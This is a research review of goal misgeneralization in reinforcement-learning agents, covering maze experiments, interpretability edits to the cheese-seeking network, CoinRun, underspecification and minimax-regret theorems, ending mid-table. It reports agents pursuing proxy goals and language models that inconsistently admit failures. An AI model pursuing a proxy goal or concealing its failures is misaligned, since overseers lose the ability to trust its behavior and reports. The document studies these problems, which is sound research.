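The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. The description "seeks yellow" is wrong for every agent that chose the green line, although it fit most of them when the line was red.

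The explanation lies in the agent's input, which consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. (These color channels are part of the image, unlike the channels that the network computes.) Pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for brightness in the red channel, the green channel or both, and training rewards all three methods equally. The table shows what four simple descriptions predict on a black background.

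| Description of the agent | Yellow gem or red line | Green line or red line | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| seeks yellow | gem | no preference | gem |
| seeks lines | red line | no preference | green line |
| seeks what is bright in the green channel | gem | green line | no preference |
| seeks what is bright in the red channel | no preference | red line | gem |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line on black, so its choice of the yellow gem isn't a preference for yellow. But many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, even though the two are equally bright in the green channel. These agents must have learned something about shape as well as brightness.

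The table also doesn't show why so few of the first 100 agents chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colors are unevenly spread over the three channels and may make objects easier to see in some channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

### Predicting one choice from another

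These 100 new agents provide the most direct test of whether behavior under one shift predicts behavior under another. Given a choice between a green line and a red line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If their goal were to seek yellow, none of them should prefer either line, since neither is yellow. If each agent instead relies on a particular color channel, those that favor the green line should also favor the yellow gem over the red line.

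An agent's first preference generally predicted its second. A straight-line fit from the first to the second has an R² of 0.56, so it accounts for 56 percent of the variation between agents in the second preference. The correlation is about 0.75, with a plausible range of about 0.65 to 0.82 for 100 agents. The description "seeks yellow" gives the same prediction for every agent, so it accounts for none of this variation.

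The fit still predicts any single agent's preference only roughly, reducing the typical error by about a third. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. Chance in the tests explains little of the difference. With 1,000 levels per pair, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Even if the agents' preferences had a standard deviation of only 10 points, this error would account for less than 3 percent of the variance.

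Differences in how much the agents rely on shape are a likelier cause. Suppose that an agent scores each object by adding *r* if it is bright in the red channel, *g* if it is bright in the green channel and *s* if it is a line, and that it tends to choose the higher score. The three pairs then measure different things:

green line − red line = (*g* + *s*) − (*r* + *s*) = *g* − *r*

yellow gem − red line = (*r* + *g*) − (*r* + *s*) = *g* − *s*

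green line − yellow gem = (*g* + *s*) − (*r* + *g*) = *s* − *r*

Comparing two lines gives no information about *s*, so it can't show which agents will pass up the gem because it is the wrong shape. But the third difference equals the first minus the second, so an observer who has measured an agent on two of these pairs could calculate roughly what it should do on the third. This would be a stricter test of a stable goal than the regression.

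Agent-8894, an outlier named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that sought only brightness in the green channel would have taken the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent learned the shape and also prefers green, though less strongly. In terms of the scores, *s* is greater than *g* and *g* is greater than *r*, so the agent should also take a green line over a yellow gem.

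Another weakness of the correlation is that the red line appears in both pairs. If some agents avoided red lines, they would favor the green line in one test and the gem in the other, which would raise the correlation even without any preference for green. Using two pairs with no object in common would rule out this explanation.

### Consistent rankings

If an agent has a fixed score for each object, its preferences should also be transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. White is bright in all three color channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. Among the oddities they list, only one agent breaks transitivity. It slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all its choices were so close to even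 that they attributed the cycle to chance. If every agent had chosen between the colors in each of these three pairs by an independent coin toss, about 128 of the 512 would have had cyclic preferences.

Brown and Young tested consistency much more thoroughly. Their agents learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. The tests used 24 objects, some with a color or shape that had never appeared in training, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. The model of these choices gives each object a score and calculates the probability that an agent chooses the first object from the difference between the two scores, using the same logistic formula as the regression on cheese and corner.

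The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest with the 89.73 percent accuracy mentioned earlier. This figure leaves out near-ties, where the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 points. Each object takes part in 23 pairs, so the scores for a held-out pair rest on about 17 other choices per object. This is good evidence that one agent's choices are consistent across new combinations of objects. All the tests used the same kind of maze, so the evidence doesn't extend to changes in the maze itself.

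Much of an object's score comes from adding a value for its color to a value for its shape. Brown and Young use a loss to measure how far predicted choices are from observed ones, and random guessing gives a loss of 0.368. Giving each agent a separate score for every object reduces the loss to 0.092, and using only sums of color and shape values reduces it to 0.125. The sums therefore achieve 88 percent of the improvement with fewer than half as many numbers. Such an agent's behavior has several influences, but they add up so regularly that the agent can equally well be described as having one goal with two ingredients.

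Shape usually mattered more than color to their agents, the opposite of the 2022 result. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the color of the walls, had the least influence of all. Image size may partly explain the difference from the 2022 result. Each object in these mazes was 16 pixels wide, whereas an object two or three pixels wide hardly has a shape.

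### The same training, different agents

Agents trained by the same procedure can differ from one another even when each is consistent. The regression on the yellow-line agents depends on both facts, because retraining produced agents with different preferences and each agent's preferences carried over from one pair to another. Agreement between seeds can also be misleading. Most of the first 100 agents chose the gem over the red line, and a researcher who had tested only that pair would have thought that they shared a goal, but their choices diverged in tests with the green line.

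Some differences are rare. Of the 512 white-line agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. A study that trained ten agents would have about a 2 percent chance of including one like it. Other agents lost their skill in unusual ways. Agent-2875, for example, did worse than random movement when both lines were bright in only one color channel, although it readily went for purple lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found these agents by searching a large set of results for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something, but a strong preference over 1,000 levels is not a statistical accident.

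Machine learning researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as its training data. One example is a simple epidemic model in which infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days fits the early data as well as 0.4 with 5 days, because both give a growth rate of 0.2. But the first predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15 percent. The early data can't show which prediction is right. Training an agent in mazes with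 only a yellow line similarly leaves open what it will do about a red one.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favor the wrong answer. Identically trained models should all fail in the same way in those cases, but they fail differently when the problem is underspecified. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test images, accuracy was 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

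How well a classifier handled one kind of image damage, such as pixelation, barely predicted how well it handled another, such as blur or low contrast. None of the correlations between these tests was clearly different from zero, which with 50 models means they were all weaker than about 0.28, far below the 0.75 in the maze. The comparison is loose, because the classifiers' scores measure skill and the agents' scores measure preference. The maze tests also shared a red line and the same color channels, while pixelation and low contrast may have no such link. Results under one shift seem to predict results under another when both depend on the same learned feature.

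The same problem appears in more recent work on sequential decisions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined five policies that behaved identically in a training task with five jobs to complete. With six to ten jobs, the policies behaved differently and succeeded at different rates. These are differences in skill, and they don't show whether the policies had different goals.

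Language models vary in this way too. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the same reinforcement learning 20 times on a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles. The reward depended only on correct answers. Across the runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34 to 49 percent, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for admitting failure as for solving puzzles. Even with the seed fixed, tiny rounding differences were enough to move the admission rate from 19 to 85 percent. Smaller experiments with two other model families did not show such a large spread.

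To test what makes a behavior vary, Feng and colleagues also trained models that sometimes opened with "Thanks for the question", without any rule for when to do so. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0 to 90 percent of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. This suggests that retraining should yield the same goal wherever training leaves little room for alternatives.

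Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected something similar when they trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line is bright only in the red channel, so the agents could rely only on that channel to see it. Given a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in the red channel, they should all have gone for the line. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two objects, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

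Some of these red-line agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80 percent of the time, which is more often than a full preference should produce. They seem to have steered around the other line, perhaps because it looked like a wall to them. A yellow line is bright in both the red and green channels, so its red component might attract these agents while its green component repels them. If so, the agents that chose the red gem should be the ones that most avoided green lines, which could be checked with the existing test results.

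## Changing the network from inside: one goal representation or several?

The maze statistics fit a mouse with two competing goals, but they also fit a mouse that only wants cheese and often fails to notice it. An experimenter can try to distinguish these two explanations by changing what the network computes while keeping the maze the same.

The experimenter feeds the network an image, stops the calculation at one layer, overwrites some of that layer's activations and lets the remaining layers finish with the new values. If the mouse then picks a different move, the overwritten activations must influence its choice. An inferred goal leads to a more specific prediction. If the mouse heads for cheese and certain activations hold the cheese's location, then overwriting them with the values for another location should send the mouse there, around any walls in the way.

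### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tried this on network 5, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. They examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with positive activations where the cheese is. These activations move when the cheese moves.

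A channel can track the cheese without affecting where the mouse goes, much as the CoinRun critic responded to the end wall while the actor walked through it. The team therefore used resampling, in which they ran the network on a second maze with different walls, recorded the values of the 11 channels, and wrote them into the network while it processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, and values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

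Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The changes with the cheese in the same place show that the channels carry something besides its location. The 40 percent figure is hard to judge by itself, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, and the mouse ignores some real cheese. A good benchmark would be how often the move changes when the cheese itself is moved.

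A broader measure gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference only in the first row, as it should. But 0.88 is 70 percent of 1.26, so most of the disturbance does not depend on where the cheese is. In their first forum post, the team say that Alex Turner found these numbers somewhat weaker than expected. They also point out that the average treats many tiny changes the same as a few large ones. That is a reasonable defense, because there is little to decide at most squares in a corridor, while the two goals call for different moves at the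 decision square.

The individual examples are more informative about the mouse's goals. When the resampled values came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, it mostly went to the top right instead. This mouse also often fails to go to real cheese in the bottom-right corner.

### One activation out of 32,768

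Mini and colleagues also edited the signal by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position in the channel, even when the real cheese was elsewhere.

To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out of 100 mazes and targeted each square in turn. For a target *n* steps from the start, they multiplied the probabilities of the *n* correct moves and took the *n*th root:

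normalized path probability = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) · π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) · … · π(*a*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁)]^(1/*n*)

Taking the root allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with one activation set to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels. If every move on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the mouse would walk straight to the target in 1.3 and 2.6 percent of attempts, respectively. These figures understate the edits' effect, because the averages include squares the mouse almost never reaches and any hesitation on the way counts as a failure.

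The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner. In the comments on the first post, a team member who was asked about the largest mazes guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse toward the top left about 50 percent of the time and toward the bottom right about 14 percent. At every distance, though, the edits made the mouse more likely to reach the target. The signal attracts the mouse everywhere, but often too weakly to overcome its other tendencies.

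This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that the mouse only wants cheese but fails to see it at a distance. The hand-made signal was equally strong wherever the experimenters put it, so the network did not have to detect anything. Yet the signal steered the mouse worst in roughly the places where the mouse neglects real cheese, so the cause must lie at least partly in how the later layers process the signal. A defender of the single-goal account could reply that those layers learned to decode the signal correctly only near the top-right corner, in which case the mouse would still have a faulty sense of where the cheese is, but the fault would arise later in the network.

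Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting cheese, and experiments on the 11 channels will understate how much the cheese affects its behavior.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another kind of edit changes all 32,768 activations at once, by adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. Let A(*m*, *c*, *x*) be the layer's activations in maze *m* with the cheese at *c* and the mouse at *x*, and let *s* be the starting square. The two vectors are

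V_cheese = A(*m*, *c*, *s*) − A(*m*, no cheese, *s*)

V_top-right = A(*m*′, *c*, *s*) − A(*m*, *c*, *s*)

where *m*′ is the same maze with an added corridor that lets the mouse get farther into the top-right corner of the picture. The edited activations are

A_edited(*m*, *c*, *x*) = A(*m*, *c*, *x*) + αV

with α = 1 to add the vector and α = −1 to subtract it. (The formula for the top-right vector printed in Mini and colleagues' paper has the two mazes the other way round and leaves the cheese out of one. The version here follows their illustration and a separate post by Turner.)

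Subtracting the cheese vector is a real test only once the mouse has left the starting square, because the normal activations change as the mouse moves while the vector stays the same. On the starting square, the subtraction trivially produces exactly the activations for a maze without cheese.

The team measured the effects at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Turner says he could not explain either failure.

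One possible explanation is that both vectors change what the network detects in the image without changing how strongly it tends to move toward anything.

| Edit | Equivalent change to the picture | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| subtract cheese vector | remove cheese that is there | turns toward the cheese less often |
| add cheese vector | add cheese where there is some already | none |
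| add top-right vector | add a corridor that is not there | heads for the corner more often |
| subtract top-right vector | remove a corridor that is not there | none |

Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, but it does not. However, the explanation in the table does not fit well with a result from another network, trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares. Turner found that adding the cheese vector to that network increased cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes, so a stronger signal for cheese already in view apparently made a difference.

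Turner's other checks mostly test how far the vectors transfer. Subtracting the cheese vector worked in every network that went out of its way for cheese, though the 2×2 network was a doubtful case. The top-right vector from one maze often worked in another, but when he added one from a small maze in a large maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle. A small maze fills only part of the picture, so its top-right corner may well lie near the middle of a large maze. If so, the vector represents a place on the screen rather than the top-right corner of the current maze.

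The two edits also work together. With the cheese vector subtracted and the top-right vector added, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Two separately adjustable drives would produce this behavior, but so would erasing the cheese from the picture and drawing in a corridor.

### A belief about the cheese or a motive to seek it

A commenter on the first post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode the mouse's belief about the cheese's location. Moving the cheese should change that belief but need not change the mouse's motivation.

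The team gave two answers. According to Peli Grietzer, several channels hold the cheese's location, but each seems to start a computation that encourages going for the cheese under slightly different conditions. On this view, the channels are more like separate triggers for cheese-seeking than entries on one shared map. The edits give this some support, since changing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while changing channel 55 had much the same effect as changing channel 88.

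The other reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. On this view, motivation has to be made of simple operations that don't look like motivation, and changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. This answers the question by definition, and by the same standard, telling someone that a shop has moved would change their motive for going there.

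Weakening the mouse's motive should make it care less about cheese wherever the cheese is, whereas changing a belief should affect only one location. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies a similar standard to a model that infers agents' goals from their movements. The model has separate channels for beliefs and desires. To show that the separation is real, the model must predict accurately, and editing each channel must change the predicted goals coherently and selectively.

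By this standard, the cheese vector mostly changes a belief. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. A vector that reduced the mouse's interest in cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. Subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze.

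A second commenter made the related point that subtracting the cheese vector from the input image would erase the cheese, so the subtraction should also work at later layers, up to the point where planning begins. Turner had tried it at every available layer and picked the one with interesting results. A systematic comparison of the layers could show where information about the cheese turns into a preference for certain moves, and any motive would have to be near that point.

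The commenter's objection only slightly weakens the evidence that the mouse pursues cheese. If channel 55 encodes a belief, then the mouse goes where it believes the cheese is, at least in part of the maze, and that is good evidence for a goal. But the objection does undermine the claim that anyone has found the goal itself inside the network.

### A channel that signals "go up"

The 2023 follow-up study that placed cheese in the bottom-right corner started at the other end of the network, in the last convolutional layer. It used two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other, and looked for channels that responded very differently to the two mazes. The activations in channel 121 had a large sum when the mouse should go up.

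The author then tested large random mazes with the mouse on the decision square and the channel's total above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, the way to it was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time, but this usually led to the corner and away from the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for "right". When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98 percent of mazes, although the cheese was to the right in 33 percent and the corner was to the right in 67 percent. The author did not control for the fact that decision squares are usually closer to the cheese in mazes like those used in training, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

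Next, the author set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40 to 52 percent. It reached the cheese in 157 mazes where the unedited mouse had failed, and failed in 35 where the unedited mouse had succeeded.

The experiment shows that channel 121 makes the mouse go up, but not that the edit removed a corner goal and let a cheese goal take over. The author chose to put the cheese in the bottom-right corner because the way there rarely leads up, so any mouse that went up less often would reach the cheese more often, even if it had no interest in cheese. Repeating the experiment with the cheese in the top-left corner would help test the second claim. If channel 121 is only an "up" signal, it should be useful there, and removing it should lower the success rate.

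The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a particular move, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. This could describe a mouse with no goal, but it could also describe one with a goal, because any network that heads for a target has to convert the target into a direction at some point. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* trained simple classifiers on each layer of the Heist network. In the third convolutional layer, they identified the item the agent was after with 99.3 percent accuracy and the direction of its next move with 63.6 percent. In the second fully connected layer, which comes later, accuracy fell to 76.8 percent for the item and rose to 67.3 percent for the direction. Direction signals near the end of the maze network are therefore not evidence that it lacks a target earlier on.

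### Edits outside the normal range

The team chose the value +5.5 because it worked well in one maze. Most of channel 55 normally has values around −0.2. An edit like this can show that the later layers can steer the mouse to a given place, but it is weaker evidence about how the mouse chooses where to go when nobody interferes, because the network may never produce such values itself.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the general argument, for language models, that two networks can respond identically to every activation pattern that occurs naturally and still respond differently to an edit that pushes the activations in a direction they never normally take. Observing normal behavior therefore can't show what such an edit will do, and for the same reason, the edit's effect may reveal little about normal behavior.

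In one maze, for example, Turner found that adding half of the top-right vector had little effect and adding all of it drew the mouse strongly to the corner. Adding five times the vector did not do much more, but adding twenty times made the mouse much more likely to go down or left. Someone who had tried only the largest multiple would have concluded that the vector drives the mouse away from the corner.

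Resampling is safer in this respect because all the values come from real mazes, although their combination with the other 117 channels is still artificial. Edits are relevant to predicting what an agent will do after a second shift only if they produce activations the shifted game could also produce.

More recent experiments on other agents have included better controls. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers located the agent's plans for its own route and for the boxes, then overwrote them to make it carry out a different plan. This succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of attempts for the agent's route, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 percent for the boxes. When they repeated the edits with randomly chosen directions in the network's activations, about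 30 percent of attempts still succeeded in most cases. Edits can evidently succeed by chance fairly often, so a success rate means little without such a comparison.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) also analyzes planning in a Sokoban network. This network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next, which the mouse cannot do. Both studies concern the agent's plans, which can change without a change in its goal. For example, a Sokoban agent that takes a different route may still be trying to get the boxes onto the targets.

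Goals are easier to edit in systems that receive them as input. *Editing the Goal* (2026) examines π0.5, a robot control model that gets its task in words. Replacing the model's internal features for the goal word with those from another instruction made the robot perform that instruction's task in up to 20 of 20 runs. Replacing combinations of features worked where replacing single features failed, much as editing 11 channels steered the mouse better than editing one. However, π0.5's designers gave it a place for a goal, and nobody knows whether the maze network has one.

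### Two drives, a faulty sense of location, or a sum of directions

The experiments provide good evidence for one of the two proposed drives, an attraction to wherever the network registers cheese, which an experimenter can move or remove. There is much less evidence for a separate drive toward the corner. Mini and colleagues report finding circuits for only one of the mouse's goals, the cheese, and neither of their vectors made the mouse less likely to go to the corner. The pull toward the corner could be a second goal or a habit of going up and right that is spread across the later layers.

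A faulty sense of location can cause goal misgeneralization in other agents. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a Minecraft-playing agent that misgeneralized because it mistook a villager for something else. If a faulty sense of location also explains the mouse's behavior, the fault must occur after the 11 channels, since the edits there bypassed detection. The later layers may treat the corner as the place where cheese usually is, which would explain why a mouse that has lost track of the cheese goes there so consistently. Such a mouse would have a single goal and a wrong belief, but it would behave almost exactly like a mouse with two goals.

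The summed directions are compatible with both readings, because they describe how the network picks a move without specifying what the directions lead to. They do seem to lead to particular places. After the edit to channel 55, the mouse found its way around walls to places without cheese. Fixed reactions to familiar images would not explain that, so the later layers must combine a location with the layout of the maze.

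One way to make progress would be to decode the cheese's position from the network's activations and check whether each move is a good one for reaching that position. If the mouse went to the corner while the later layers still registered the cheese in its true position, a wrong belief about where the cheese was could not be the reason. Arghal and colleagues used this approach on their language model, judging its moves against a map of the grid decoded from its activations. But many of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the actual maze, 86.6 percent of them on 7×7 grids and 61.1 percent on 15×15 grids. In those cases the decoded map was a poor guide to the information the model had. A decoder for the mouse would first have to be shown to be reliable in training-like mazes, where the mouse nearly always gets the cheese.

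## How the training mix changes the goal that appears

A researcher who knows what an agent encountered in training may be able to predict its goal without watching it in a changed game. Such a prediction could cover changes that nobody has tested. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary the training levels and keep the test the same.

### Random coins and wider cheese regions

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. They kept a separate count of agents that died or got stuck, so that a loss of skill would not be mistaken for a change of goal.

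An agent that didn't seek the coins in those levels would lose little reward. In Armstrong and colleagues' large test, a standard agent touched 59 percent of randomly placed coins, probably without seeking them. An agent like that would miss 41 percent of the coins in 2 percent of the levels, losing about 0.8 percent of its total reward. A difference of roughly that size was apparently enough to affect training.

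The agents' behavior changed more slowly in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues widened the region around the top-right corner where the cheese could appear during training, from 1 to 16 squares a side. As the region grew, the agents did better in tests where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because location was already an imperfect proxy in smaller regions.

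The results may differ because the two sweeps add different kinds of variety. Even a small share of randomly placed coins includes some near the start of a level, whereas a mouse trained with cheese only in a 5×5 region never encounters it in the bottom-right corner.

Yet in DeepMind's replication of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that a narrow range of coin positions was enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level collected coins placed anywhere in the test levels. The results are averages over ten seeds. The researchers used a training algorithm other than PPO and a network with memory, so the benefit of varying the coin's position doesn't depend on PPO or on the agent lacking memory.

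The games may differ because of what the agents see. CoinRun's screen scrolls with the character, so a coin two platforms ahead looks much the same near the end of a level as near the start. The mouse sees its whole maze at once, so distant cheese appears in a part of the image where cheese never appeared during training. Neither study tested this explanation.

Shah and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of whether the coin attracts an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coins were visible or invisible. Coins in the middle of a level hardly attracted it, and it touched them by accident.

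In all these sweeps, the researchers varied the same feature in training that they changed in the test, so an agent trained with some randomly placed coins had already practiced for the test. Langosco and colleagues don't report how the agents from their sweep behaved at a permeable wall, so it remains open whether correcting the goal for one change also corrects it for another. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but they consider the need to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deploying a system a core difficulty.

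### What a gradual change can mean

When success rises little by little with the share of random coins or the size of the cheese region, it is tempting to conclude that one drive is slowly gaining on another. The averages fit other patterns equally well. Suppose that ten agents with the same training mix collect 60 percent of the coins between them:

| Pattern | Rate of each agent | What decides whether it takes the coin |
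|---|---|---|
| two drives, equally balanced everywhere | about 60% | chance |
| two drives that depend on context | about 60% | where the coin is |
| one goal per agent | 100% for six agents, 0% for four | the training seed |

In the last row, a richer training mix would replace one goal with another in more and more of the agents, and the average would still rise smoothly. A reader could distinguish the three cases with separate rates for each agent and each coin position.

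A sudden change in behavior would not settle the question either. An agent might be drawn to both the coin and something else, and almost always follow the stronger pull. If training then raises the coin's pull from slightly below the other to slightly above it, the agent's behavior flips.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to showing a mixture inside one agent. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it. Each shield destroys one monster and is then used up, so shields are useful only while monsters remain. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, so the agent's success causes the distribution shift.

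The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but less than if shields had been its only goal. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit its training, from "always prefer shields" to "prefer shields when there are monsters", and place its test behavior in the middle. Agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. Longer training episodes therefore removed the surplus interest in shields.

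These are still averages over 100 episodes. In another grid world, the same researchers measured behavior separately for each situation. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster the more of them are left, and it learns continuously in a world that never resets. Early in training, it chopped even when only one to three trees remained, and it usually wiped them out. Much later, it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. An average chopping rate would have hidden that threshold. Measuring CoinRun agents the same way would show how strongly the agent is drawn to the coin at different distances.

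### Two theorems about rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask when training can rule out a proxy goal. Call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the intended return by more than *C*. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let β be their larger share in the test. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

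Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in the test but whose intended return there is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy optimally, which by definition is also optimal for the intended goal. In every distinguishing level, it pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than *C*. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In the test, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels.

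Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, rewards are not discounted, and a corner-seeking mouse never gets cheese that is elsewhere. The cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels and 90 percent of test levels, and training tolerates an error of 0.02.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in the test | Largest loss in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
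| goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

Both policies are good enough to end training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that their theorem establishes a possibility and does not model which policy networks tend to learn. An agent can also still learn the proxy goal when α exceeds ε. A proxy-seeker that picks up some of the intended reward by accident, as the CoinRun agent does, loses less than the proof allows for, so it can still be good enough to end training with a larger share of distinguishing levels.

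Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the best expected return possible there minus the policy's own:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Under *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives each policy its highest average regret, and training aims to find the policy for which this worst case is lowest. According to Theorem 2, any policy whose worst case is within ε of the lowest achievable also has an intended return within ε of the best in the test.

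The agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level, with zero regret. An approximate minimax-regret policy, which comes within ε of that, has an average regret of at most ε under any mix the adversary could choose, including the test mix. In the example, the adversary would choose only mazes with moved cheese, however rare they were originally, because the corner-seeker's regret there is 1, far above the permitted 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible mix must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

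"Every possible mix" means every mix of levels from a set fixed in advance, which is the main limitation for a second shift. The guarantee would extend to permeable walls in CoinRun only if the adversary could build levels with them and the reward in those levels were correct.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Against an adversary, the agent does best by choosing each side half the time, which leaves a regret of 0.5. The adversary can always force that much regret by choosing between these two levels, so minimizing worst-case regret gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 in other levels.

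Training with an adversary that minimizes the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret does not work, because the adversary can choose levels that no policy can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was unreachable in around 80 percent of the mazes in the adversary's collection for most training mixes, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to perform well in any kind of level.

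### Three games with a controlled mix

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13×13 grid with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, and also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on them. They then tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training samples levels from the fixed mix, and the last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels the mix needed before agents trained this way pursued the intended goal.

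| Game | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese in the corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
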